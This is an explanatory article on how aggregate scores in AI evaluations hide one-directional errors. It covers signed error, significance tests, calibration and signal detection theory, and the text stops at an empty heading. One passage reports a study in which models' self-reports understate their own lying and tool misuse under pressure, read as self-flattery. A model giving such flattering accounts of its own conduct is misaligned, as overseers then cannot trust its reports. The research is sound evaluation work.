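# How average scores hide one-directional bias in AI evaluations

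## What an average score keeps and what it discards

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of items and compare its answers with answers they take to be correct. They summarise the comparison in an aggregate score, such as the percentage of right answers, the average error or the rate of agreement with human judges. Most aggregate scores count mistakes or measure their size but leave out their direction. A model that marks essays too high as often as too low can get the same score as one that marks nearly every essay too low. The difference matters most when one model makes thousands of judgements, because mistakes in one direction add up in a total, where mistakes in both directions would tend to offset each other.

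Many evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots, are benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. GSM8K, for example, uses grade-school word problems to stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its metric is exact match, which counts a final answer as right only if it equals the correct one. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching, alone or beside other metrics, and 17.1% used an automated judge, a language model that grades or labels the output of models or people. Their sample stops at 2024, and the share using automated judges is probably higher now. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) describes automatic grading, often by a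 language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems.

### Errors with and without a sign

Evaluators count mistakes against a reference label, the answer they treat as correct, such as an expert's mark or the majority vote of several annotators. In its international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines error as the measured value minus a reference value (*2.16 measurement error*). If a model gives an essay 5 and the reference label is 6, the signed error is 5 − 6 = −1. The absolute error drops the minus sign and is 1. Accuracy, the share of items on which the answer matches the reference label, also discards the error's size, since it counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by four.

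According to the same entry, people can know the error when they have agreed on a conventional reference value, but not when the reference is a true value that nobody can observe. This applies to AI evaluations because nobody can observe the true quality of an essay, for example. A signed error in an AI evaluation is therefore relative to the label, and if the people who wrote the labels were too generous, a fair model will look harsh.

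JCGM also separates random error from systematic error, the part that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. A tilt, a consistent shift of errors or judgements towards one side, is a systematic error. Repeating a measurement exposes random error but not a tilt. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had an automated judge pass or fail 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail requests. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a team that tested it only this way would have found almost nothing wrong. But the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time.

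### Two graders with the same score

Suppose two graders mark essays, and each is off by exactly one point on every essay. The erratic grader marks high or low at random, with equal odds, while the strict grader always marks low. If four essays have reference marks of 6, 7, 5 and 8, the erratic grader might give them 7, 6, 6 and 7, and the strict grader will give them 5, 6, 4 and 7.

Both graders have an accuracy of zero, since neither gives the reference mark, and both have a mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) of 1. But the mean signed error, which averages the errors with their plus or minus signs kept, is about 0 for the erratic grader and −1 for the strict one.

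A more elaborate average doesn't help. Statisticians often square each error before averaging, so that large misses weigh more, and the resulting mean squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the mean signed error, and variance is the average squared difference between each error and the bias. Mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance because each error is the bias plus a deviation. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations do. The mean squared error is therefore 0² + 1 = 1 for the erratic grader and (−1)² + 0 = 1 for the strict grader.

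The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called the spread "noise", told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that this equation is trivial as mathematics but extremely important in practice, because it treats noise and bias equally. He suspected that noise is often the larger problem. Treating them equally is right for a single judgement, because a student who gets one mark from either grader ends up one point away from the fair mark.

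Averaging reduces random errors but leaves a consistent bias unchanged. Suppose a strict grader and an erratic grader each mark the same 400 essays from one school, and we use each grader's marks to estimate the school's average. The strict grader marks every essay one point too low, so the estimated average is also one point too low. The erratic grader's errors are random, with an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of one point, so they mostly offset one another. If they are independent from essay to essay, the standard error of their mean (the typical distance by which chance moves it away from zero) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of essays, or 1/√400 = 0.05 points.

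| | Erratic grader | Strict grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Mean signed error | about 0 | −1 |
| Typical size of error in the mean of 400 essays | 0.05 | 1 |

Real graders make both kinds of error, and a bias too small to notice on any one essay can still account for most of the error in a total. Consider a grader with a bias of 0.1 points and random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single essay, bias contributes 0.01 to a mean squared error of 1.01, or about 1%. In the mean of n essays, the variance term shrinks to 1/n while the bias term stays at 0.01. The two terms are equal at 100 essays, and bias makes up 80% of the squared error at 400 essays and 99% at 10,000. A small bias therefore matters when one model marks a whole intake, because the same bias affects every essay, whereas the differing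 biases of fifty human markers would partly offset one another.

Error bars would not reveal the strict grader's bias either. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and there are good reasons to use both more widely. The US standards agency NIST has used data from 22 frontier models to show that a family of statistical models can often quantify the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely. But a narrower interval around an accuracy figure only limits how much of that figure could be due to chance. Detecting whether the mistakes lean one way requires a test that uses the direction of each mistake.

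Some published results report both kinds of average. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares methods for predicting how often language models show various behaviours. One method uses average behaviour across models, and another uses what a model reports about itself. Each produced 93 predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. The cross-model average had a mean absolute error of 0.18 and a mean signed error of −0.01. For self-report, these errors were 0.25 and −0.19.

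A reader who has both the mean absolute error and the mean signed error can calculate how much error comes from overestimates and how much from underestimates, because the two parts add up to the first figure and their difference is the second. Self-report's mean absolute error of 0.25 consists of 0.03 from overestimates and 0.22 from underestimates, so 88% of its error is in one direction. The cross-model average's 0.18 divides almost evenly. Self-report therefore underestimates fairly consistently, but absolute error alone would show only that it is somewhat less accurate than the cross-model average.

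### How direction gets lost

Direction can disappear from an evaluation in at least five ways:

- The metric drops the sign, as accuracy and absolute error do.
- Opposite errors cancel: in an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model is slightly generous to one group and equally harsh to another, so its mean error is zero while its estimate of the gap between the groups is wrong.
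- The test holds only one kind of case, such as harmful requests, and a model that refuses everything gets full marks.
- The shift does not change whether an answer counts as correct, as when a summary softens a finding without stating anything false.
- The judge or the reference label leans the same way as the model, and the mistake never registers as one.

One-directional biases include leniency (giving higher marks than the work deserves), hedging (expressing more doubt than the evidence warrants), drift to neutral (labelling a charged text as if it took no side) and inaction (preferring whichever option involves doing nothing).

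Measures of probability calibration, which compare stated confidence with how often the answer is right, usually drop the sign of the error. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench* that a model with a calibration error of 5 could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. They asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail, and kept the sign of the discrepancy. Fourteen models came out as optimistic and two as pessimistic.

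Those labels need some caution. The score is the success estimate minus (100 − failure estimate), which is the same as adding the two estimates and subtracting 100. Its sign therefore shows whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100, which differs from optimism in the ordinary sense. A model that always answered 90 for success and 10 for failure would score zero, even if those answers were too hopeful, while one that answered 50 and 60 would count as optimistic.

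### When an average is enough

Aggregate scores have strong practical advantages. A single number per model is compact and lets anyone compare dozens of models. NAAIMES credits automated evaluations with scale and with consistency from one model to the next. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release on the review by Bean and colleagues, describes benchmarks as the standard way to compare and rank AI systems. It notes that they also shape research priorities and increasingly figure in regulation, including the EU's AI Act. Long lists of individual errors would probably be impractical for these uses.

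For some decisions, the average is the right quantity to use. A firm that wants software to read invoices, and pays the same to fix every misread invoice, should buy the most accurate model. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) objects to treating equally accurate models as interchangeable, but allows that which items a model gets wrong may be secondary for many applications.

A tilt can even be harmless. The strict grader, unlike the erratic one, puts all four essays in the right order, so a teacher awarding a prize should prefer the strict grader. A tilt can also be harmless in regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which the true slope is 0.50. Scores without error gave an estimate of 0.49. Adding one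 point to every score left the estimate at 0.49, while random error shrank it to 0.29.

The guide does note a drawback. The scores were meant to run from 0 to 2 but now ran up to 3, and without true labels a researcher could not tell whether to subtract a point from every score or conclude that the sample contained no zeros. A researcher who knows the bias can correct for it, as JCGM observes of systematic error in general. Adding one point to each of the strict grader's marks makes them all correct, but no such correction exists for the coin toss. The correction requires knowing the sign of the error, which the usual averages discard.

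It also requires the tilt to be the same for everyone. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0 in their statistical model, and had three imaginary annotators label the records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
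| Misses 25% of events among treated patients, 1% among the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events among treated patients, 30% among the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. Of the two accurate ones, the annotator at 93.6% made the drug look safer than it was, and the annotator at 93.8% made it look more dangerous. Both err by missing real events, so a signed average over all the records would be negative for both and would not show that they bias the study in opposite directions. To see the difference, researchers have to compute the signed error separately for treated and untreated patients. This is a simulation with error rates chosen to make the point, but *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators for social science, warns that a model can look acceptable on a coarse metric and still change a study's answer.

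That kind of breakdown isn't possible from a published average alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark-level scores hide many validity problems, and proposes that evaluators publish the result for every item alongside the aggregate wherever law and ethics allow.

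## How to test whether errors lean one way

Anyone who has the item-level results can test whether errors lean one way with simple arithmetic. Before seeing the data, the analyst should write down which direction counts as positive and, for behaviours, what a high value means. Someone who decides this afterwards can find an explanation for either sign. For scores, a positive error usually means the score is too high. For behaviours, overestimating how often a model lies makes it look worse, while overestimating how often it answers correctly makes it look better.

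Suppose a model marks eight essays out of 100 and its signed errors are −9, −3, +4, −7, −12, −6, +1 and −8. They add up to −40, so the mean signed error is −5. Without their signs they add up to 50, so the mean absolute error is 6.25. Dividing the size of the first figure by the second gives a ratio:

|mean signed error| / mean absolute error = 5 / 6.25 = 0.8

The ratio is 0 when overestimates and underestimates balance and 1 when every error falls on the same side. It has no units, so evaluators can use it to compare a tilt in essay marks with a tilt in probabilities. But it depends on the number of items, because even errors with no tilt rarely cancel exactly. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio averages about 1/√n, which is 0.35 for eight items and 0.05 for 400. A ratio of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable with 25 items but strong evidence of a tilt with 2,500.

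Ranking methods by absolute error can give a different order from ranking them by this ratio. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the models' self-reports had an absolute error of 0.25 and a signed error of −0.19, which gives a ratio of 0.76. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers had a slightly larger absolute error, 0.27, but a signed error of only −0.07 and a ratio of 0.26.

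The difference between the two framings measures how far a model shifts its answer when the question is about itself. Four of the nine evaluations show the pattern (the differences come from unrounded figures):

| Behaviour predicted | Signed error, about itself | Signed error, about AI agents in general | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.32 |
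| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

Across the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the average shift was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to −0.11. On exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the shift went the other way. Self-flattery would explain that reversal, but a general habit of giving low numbers would not. In the first row, though, self-reports were almost unbiased and the large difference came from overestimates about other agents, so we can't tell from a shift between two framings alone which one is wrong.

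Before scoring the test data, the researchers predicted in writing that no signed error for self-reports would be positive. The prediction held on all eight evaluations it covered. They added the comparison of the two framings afterwards, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

### Three tests on the same eight essays

A mean error of −5 on eight essays might be luck. The three usual tests assume that errors don't lean either way, so each error could as easily have had the opposite sign. Eight errors can have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of plus and minus signs, and each test's p-value is the share of those patterns that are at least as lopsided as the one observed.

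The sign test uses only the signs of the errors. Six of the eight errors are negative, and 74 of the 256 possible sign patterns are split at least as unevenly in either direction, so p = 0.29. This test gives little evidence that the marks lean one way.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes some account of the errors' size. The analyst ranks the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring signs, and adds the ranks of the positive ones. Here +1 has rank 1 and +4 has rank 3, for a total of 4. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, seven give a total of 4 or less and another seven are equally extreme the other way, so p = 14/256 = 0.055.

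The sign-flip permutation test keeps the actual size of each error and recalculates the mean for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Six of the 256 patterns give a mean of −5 or lower and six give +5 or higher, so p = 12/256 = 0.047. With hundreds of items there are too many patterns to list, so a computer draws several thousand at random.

The last two results fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 but are practically the same. The sign test differs because it doesn't use the sizes of the errors, and both positive errors are small, but it needs fewer assumptions. The other two tests assume that errors would be symmetrical around zero if there were no tilt. A few huge errors can also strongly affect the sign-flip test.

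The tests can also disagree because they measure different things. If nine students get one mark too few and a tenth gets nine too many, the mean signed error is zero, but the sign test gives p = 0.02. The errors don't change the school's average, but most of the students still have a fair complaint about their marks.

Very small samples can't produce a significant result. With five items, even five errors on the same side give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. *Strangers to Themselves* had only five or six data points for some comparisons and relied on confidence intervals for those instead.

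### Paired verdicts

Yes-or-no verdicts have no size, but disagreements still have a direction. Suppose a model and a human reviewer check 200 posts for abuse. The model flags 20 posts that the reviewer passes, and passes 5 that the reviewer flags. Call these counts b and c. The direction of disagreement is

(b − c) / (b + c) = (20 − 5) / 25 = +0.6

where +1 would mean that the model is the stricter one in every disagreement. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance:

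χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 14² / 25 = 7.84

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. A second model with counts of 13 and 12 would have the same 87.5% agreement with the reviewer, a direction of +0.04 and a test statistic of zero. The test does not use the 175 posts on which the model and reviewer agree. When b and c are small, analysts use an exact version of the test, which is the sign test applied to the disagreements.

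The direction of the errors also depends on the mix of cases. If nearly all the posts are harmless, the model has many more chances to flag a harmless post than to miss a harmful one. Comparing sensitivity and specificity reduces this problem because each is calculated on only one type of post.

The same calculation can compare one model under two conditions. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese. In one task, the models had to spot conversations that stigmatised mental illness. Qwen3 caught 54 such conversations only in English and 13 only in Chinese, a direction of +0.61. For GPT-4o, the counts were 31 and 16, a direction of +0.32.

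In the other task, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Xu and Hu coded these levels from 0 to 3 and subtracted the reference label from the model's rating:

| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, English | 44.6% | 0.766 | +0.294 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 43.3% | 0.782 | +0.212 | 0.27 |
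| Qwen3-32B, English | 44.7% | 0.817 | +0.487 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 41.7% | 0.859 | +0.447 | 0.52 |

Both models overrate severity in both languages, but less so in Chinese. The Wilcoxon test gives p below 0.000001 for GPT-4o's shift between languages and p = 0.03 for Qwen3's. The Chinese ratings have a mean signed error closer to zero but larger absolute errors. Qwen3 underrated 46 posts only in Chinese and 17 only in English, and it overrated 36 only in each language. In Chinese it therefore underrated more posts without overrating fewer, which pulled the mean signed error towards zero. This is no improvement for the people whose posts it now underrates, which is a good reason to report the mean signed and absolute errors together.

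Translation could account for part of this, since the Chinese posts were machine-translated from an English dataset. When Xu and Hu repeated the test with a different translator, Qwen3 still had extra underratings (33 against 10), but GPT-4o's shrank from 43 against 11 to 24 against 15. Both models are also well behind current ones.

### Errors with unequal opportunities

When there are three possible answers, a raw count of errors in each direction can mislead, because the test may offer more opportunities for one kind of error than for another. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, dealt with this by dividing by the number of opportunities. Their 300 arithmetic problems each describe two people, and the model has to decide whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. For the answer "more", the directional error rate is

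wrong answers of "more" / problems where "more" is wrong

The correct answer is "more" in 87 of the 300 problems, so a model can wrongly answer "more" in the other 213. It can wrongly answer "less" in 181 problems and "equal" in 206.

Shafiei and colleagues tested six models in May 2025 with 14 versions of each prompt. Some versions included the word "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question or in a suggestive remark, such as a comment that a person often spends more. With neutral wording at the start of the prompt, error rates towards "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers concluded that wrong answers generally shift towards the cue word. Including "equal" raised the error rate towards "equal" to as much as 94%, although models rarely made that error otherwise.

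The detailed figures for Sonnet 3.7 don't fit this pattern well. A direct question with "more" at the start lowered its rate of errors towards "more" from 26% to 20%, and a remark containing "less" raised it to 51%. So the wording shifted the errors, but sometimes away from the cue word.

The study also shows the value of a comparison group. With the direct "more" question, describing the second person as "a woman" raised Sonnet's error rate towards "more" from 20% to 46%, and describing them as "a man" raised it to 45%. A researcher who tested only "a woman" might have reported a bias about women.

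When the models reasoned step by step in free text, most directional error rates fell below 30%. Some of the remaining errors came from phrasing. After a "less" cue, a model that had correctly worked out that the second person spent more might reply that the first person spent less, which was scored as "less". Newer models would probably make fewer errors on such simple sums, but any model can appear biased if the scoring rule misclassifies correct answers in one direction.

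### Noise floors and null results

Many audits report the absolute size of a bias, such as the gap between a model's average scores in two languages. An absolute value can't be negative, so it comes out above zero even when no bias exists. If item-level errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and no tilt, the average of n errors lies at a typical distance from zero of

σ × √(2 / (πn))

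If a model's errors have a standard deviation of one mark and don't lean either way, its measured bias on 400 essays will still differ from zero by about 0.04 marks on average, by chance. Averaging the absolute biases of ten such models doesn't reduce this figure, because absolute values can't cancel out. An auditor therefore needs a noise floor, which is the gap the same procedure produces when nothing relevant has changed.

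*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) scored ten open models on whether they found a stereotyped or a counter-stereotyped sentence more likely, with 0.5 meaning no preference. It used 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. To measure the noise floor, Kumar reworded the English items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording typically moved a model's average score by 0.008, which is also what the formula gives for about 360 items.

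Spanish scores were 0.007 below the English average, no more than the noise floor. Hindi scores were 0.030 below the English average. Without a noise floor, an auditor might have reported both gaps as differences in bias.

Signed results can also mislead when they are not independent. Scores were lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. A sign test that treated these as 70 independent results would give a p-value that is far too small, because all ten models read the same translations and one odd translation could shift all their scores together. Kumar therefore averaged the ten models' changes within each item and ran the sign-flip test across items. Hindi, Korean and Swahili scores had clearly fallen further than rewording alone would explain. French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable drop.

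Finding no shift is weak evidence that none exists unless the test could have detected one. To check this, Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded English scores, where the true shift was zero, and reran the whole analysis 200 times for each size. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. Failing to detect a shift of 0.02 for a single model and language is therefore almost no evidence that the shift is absent.

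The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Kumar's changes had a standard deviation of 0.208, so detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language. Similarly, if a grader had a bias of 0.1 marks and a random spread of one mark, an auditor would need about 785 marked essays to have a good chance of noticing the bias.

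*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives an example of a null result from too little data. The study followed human forecasts on 179 questions on Metaculus, a prediction platform, before and after ChatGPT's launch to see whether they had moved towards language models' forecasts. After accounting for movement towards the true outcome, the estimated pull towards the models' forecasts was +0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to +0.073. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and suggested that about 500 questions would be adequate. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 1,300 questions.

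Labelling errors can also make a real bias seem absent. In one widely used copy of StereoSet, the source of most of Kumar's items, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, which is easy to read the wrong way round. Another dataset, BBQ, lists its answers in random order, so a researcher who relies on the order gives each item an arbitrary direction. When Kumar put both errors back into the analysis, English appeared slightly anti-stereotypical and none of the drops was statistically reliable. A researcher can catch a swapped label by reading a few items beside their labels, but not by adding an artificial shift to the finished scores.

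### The sign of a calibration error

Expected calibration error is a common measure of probability calibration. An analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. If one model always gives 80% confidence and another always gives 60%, and both are right 70% of the time, each has an expected calibration error of 0.10. The signed errors are +0.10 for the first model and −0.10 for the second. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 75% confidence would accept every answer from the first model and none from the second, although both are right equally often.

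If the signs are kept throughout, the calculation becomes average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows this measure of overconfidence from psychology. It found that models, like people, became more overconfident as questions got harder and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. A test that mixes hard and easy questions can therefore have a signed error of zero. For example, if a model is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 70% right, the signed error is 0 and the expected calibration error is 0.10.

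*V-ECE* (2026) solves this by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In the example, each part is 0.05. Reporting both parts shows how large the error is and how it divides between overconfidence and underconfidence.

Calibration error also has a noise floor. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions, split evenly into ten bins, and got about 70% right in each, its expected calibration error would be about 0.11 by chance alone. *CHAIN* (2026), which proposes a forecasting method, checks its results with four estimators of calibration error, two of which correct for this. The signed error needs no such correction, because chance moves it up as often as down.

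Probabilities can be wrong in two ways. A forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 10% to events that happen 20% of the time, is too extreme but doesn't favour "yes" or "no". One who gives 60% to events that happen half the time predicts "yes" too strongly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits a separate parameter for each error, in a study where people judged the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. Researchers who report "overconfidence" should say which error they mean.

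### Signed errors in AI forecasts

Spiro also computed signed errors for three models on 568 Metaculus questions, subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. All three gave "yes" too high a probability:

| Model | Mean signed error | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.115 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.149 |

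The two columns are almost equal, so nearly all of the calibration error is in one direction. GPT-4o's signed figure is slightly larger than its other figure, which would be impossible if both used the same bin averages, so the two must have been calculated slightly differently. The models' errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.77 on average, and averaging their forecasts would leave most of the bias.

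The cause of the tilt is less clear. If only 35% of the questions resolved as "yes", a model that knew nothing and always answered 50% would have a signed error of +0.15. Part of the apparent preference for "yes" could therefore be ignorance combined with a question set where most answers are "no".

Asking about both true and false outcomes helps to separate these explanations. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares accuracy on original questions, where the correct answer is "yes", with accuracy on altered versions, where it is "no". Its bias index is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the altered versions, and it runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". GPT-OSS got 18% of the originals and 78% of the altered versions right, for an index of −0.6. Another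 model got 93% and 9%, for an index of +0.8. The second model looks far better on the original questions alone, but after correction for bias, accuracy was 52% for GPT-OSS and 45% for the other model, both close to guessing.

Training can also change the direction of a tilt. Cho and Koshiyama, who compared separate estimates of success and failure, tested eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. All five Qwen models moved towards pessimism and all four Llama models towards optimism. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the tilt disappeared in every model they checked, so the models could at least report a number correctly. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias removed only about a third of its tilt.

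The most one-sided result comes from mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. Its mean signed error was +0.51, and it was overconfident in all five confidence bands. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking. In comparisons between a conjecture the model resolved and one it didn't, the resolved conjecture had the higher estimate 71% of the time, so someone choosing which problems to try first could use the ranking without correcting the estimates.

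Other evidence also points towards overconfidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Nel, who found frontier models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. AI forecasting has improved quickly, though, and the biases of older models may not carry over to new ones. Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best systems about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Researchers would have to compute signed errors for the new systems too.

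### Where a signed mean fails

An error has a sign only if the possible outcomes have an order. If a model sorts news articles into sport, politics and health, a wrong label is neither too high nor too low. An analyst can still compare pairs of categories, for example by counting how often the model labels politics as health and how often it labels health as politics, then applying McNemar's test to the two counts. Changes in how certain a text sounds can have a sign, but only after someone places words such as "may" and "will" on a scale.

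The reference must also be trustworthy. If the labels are too generous, a larger sample only makes a fair model's apparent harshness more statistically significant. Where there is no agreed reference, the score may be misleading. In Kumar's stereotype tests, scores on individual items were about as far from 0.5 in most other languages as in English. The average still moved closer to 0.5 in translation, which looks like a reduction in bias, because the models' preferences followed the English pattern only weakly and partly cancelled out.

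A signed mean can also miss errors that run in opposite directions in different subgroups. In the depression task, Xu and Hu found that both models overrated minimal and mild cases in both languages, while the downward shift in Chinese was greatest for moderate and severe cases. Any scale with fixed ends produces some reversal, because raters cannot underrate a minimal case or overrate a severe one. A model that rated every post "mild" or "moderate" at random would have a mean signed error of about zero on a balanced test, while overrating every minimal case and underrating every severe one. Computing the signed error separately at each reference level would reveal this pattern.

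## Ability and threshold in yes-or-no judgements

When a model answers only yes or no, scoring it separately on each reference label gives two rates. If the model inspects items for faults, the hit rate (H, also called sensitivity) is the share of faulty items it flags, and the false-alarm rate (F, or 1 minus specificity) is the share of sound items it flags. A model can raise its hit rate by getting better at recognising faults or by flagging more items of every kind, but flagging more of every kind also raises its false-alarm rate.

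Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, it began in the 1950s with work on signals passing through noisy communication channels. Researchers then found that it could describe how people detect simple sounds and lights (Swets, Branneman and colleagues, *Signal Detection by Human Observers*). David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

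The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for answering "yes". Faulty items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The judge answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence from sound items follows one bell curve and the evidence from faulty items follows another with the same spread. Ability is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). The threshold's position, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between the peaks. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

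d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The threshold lies z(H) standard deviations below the peak for faulty items and −z(F) standard deviations above the peak for sound items, and d′ is the sum of these two distances. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell faulty items from sound ones. The judge leans towards "yes" when c is negative and towards "no" when c is positive. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

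What to do about a poor result depends on whether it comes from ability or threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faults as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved, not because they have become worse at seeing faults. A new instruction may be enough for a model that misses faults because its threshold is too high, but it probably won't help one that can't recognise them.

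### Two models with the same ability

Suppose models B and C each inspect 100 faulty and 100 sound items. B flags 95 of the faulty items and 35 of the sound ones, while C flags 65 of the faulty items and 5 of the sound ones. Both models judge 160 of the 200 items correctly.

For B, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.35) is −0.385, so d′ is 2.03 and c is −0.63. For C, z(0.65) is 0.385 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives the same d′ and a c of +0.63. The two models tell the items apart equally well but have opposite thresholds.

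Their accuracy differs as soon as the mix of items changes. If s is the share of faulty items, the formula in Swets (1986), *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, is

accuracy = s × H + (1 − s) × (1 − F)

| | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 95% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| c | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| Accuracy, 50% of items faulty | 80% | 80% |
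| Accuracy, 90% of items faulty | 92% | 68% |
| Accuracy, 10% of items faulty | 68% | 92% |

When 90% of the items are faulty, B appears far better than C, but only because B's threshold suits that mix. A program that flagged every item would score 90%, well above C, without being able to tell faulty items from sound ones.

A balanced test only partly solves the problem. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but on equal numbers of old and new faces the first person scores 84% and the second 74%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same two figures. It removes the effect of the mix of old and new faces but still favours a threshold near the midpoint.

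A test with only one kind of item can't separate ability from threshold. Wixted points out that someone who says "yes" to 25 faces, all of which they have seen before, could have an excellent memory or no memory at all. A refusal test with only harmful requests has the same weakness.

### When a lopsided threshold is right

A c other than zero isn't necessarily a mistake. Landy shows that the best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of error costs. The judge should answer "yes" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

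β = (share of sound items / share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Under the equal-spread assumption, the best c is ln(β)/d′. If 90% of items are faulty and both errors are equally bad, β is 1/9 and the best c for a model with B's ability is −1.08. Using that threshold would raise B's accuracy from 92% to 93%, so B answers "yes" slightly too rarely for this mix. On an even mix, B's actual threshold would be best if a miss were about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

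The two considerations can also favour opposite thresholds. Airport baggage screeners rarely see a bomb, which favours a high threshold, but missing one would be disastrous, which favours a low threshold. If one bag in a hundred contained a bomb and a miss did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best c would be zero. An evaluator who reports that a model leans towards "yes" should therefore also report the mix of cases the model will face in use and how much harm each kind of error would do.

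### Where d′ can mislead

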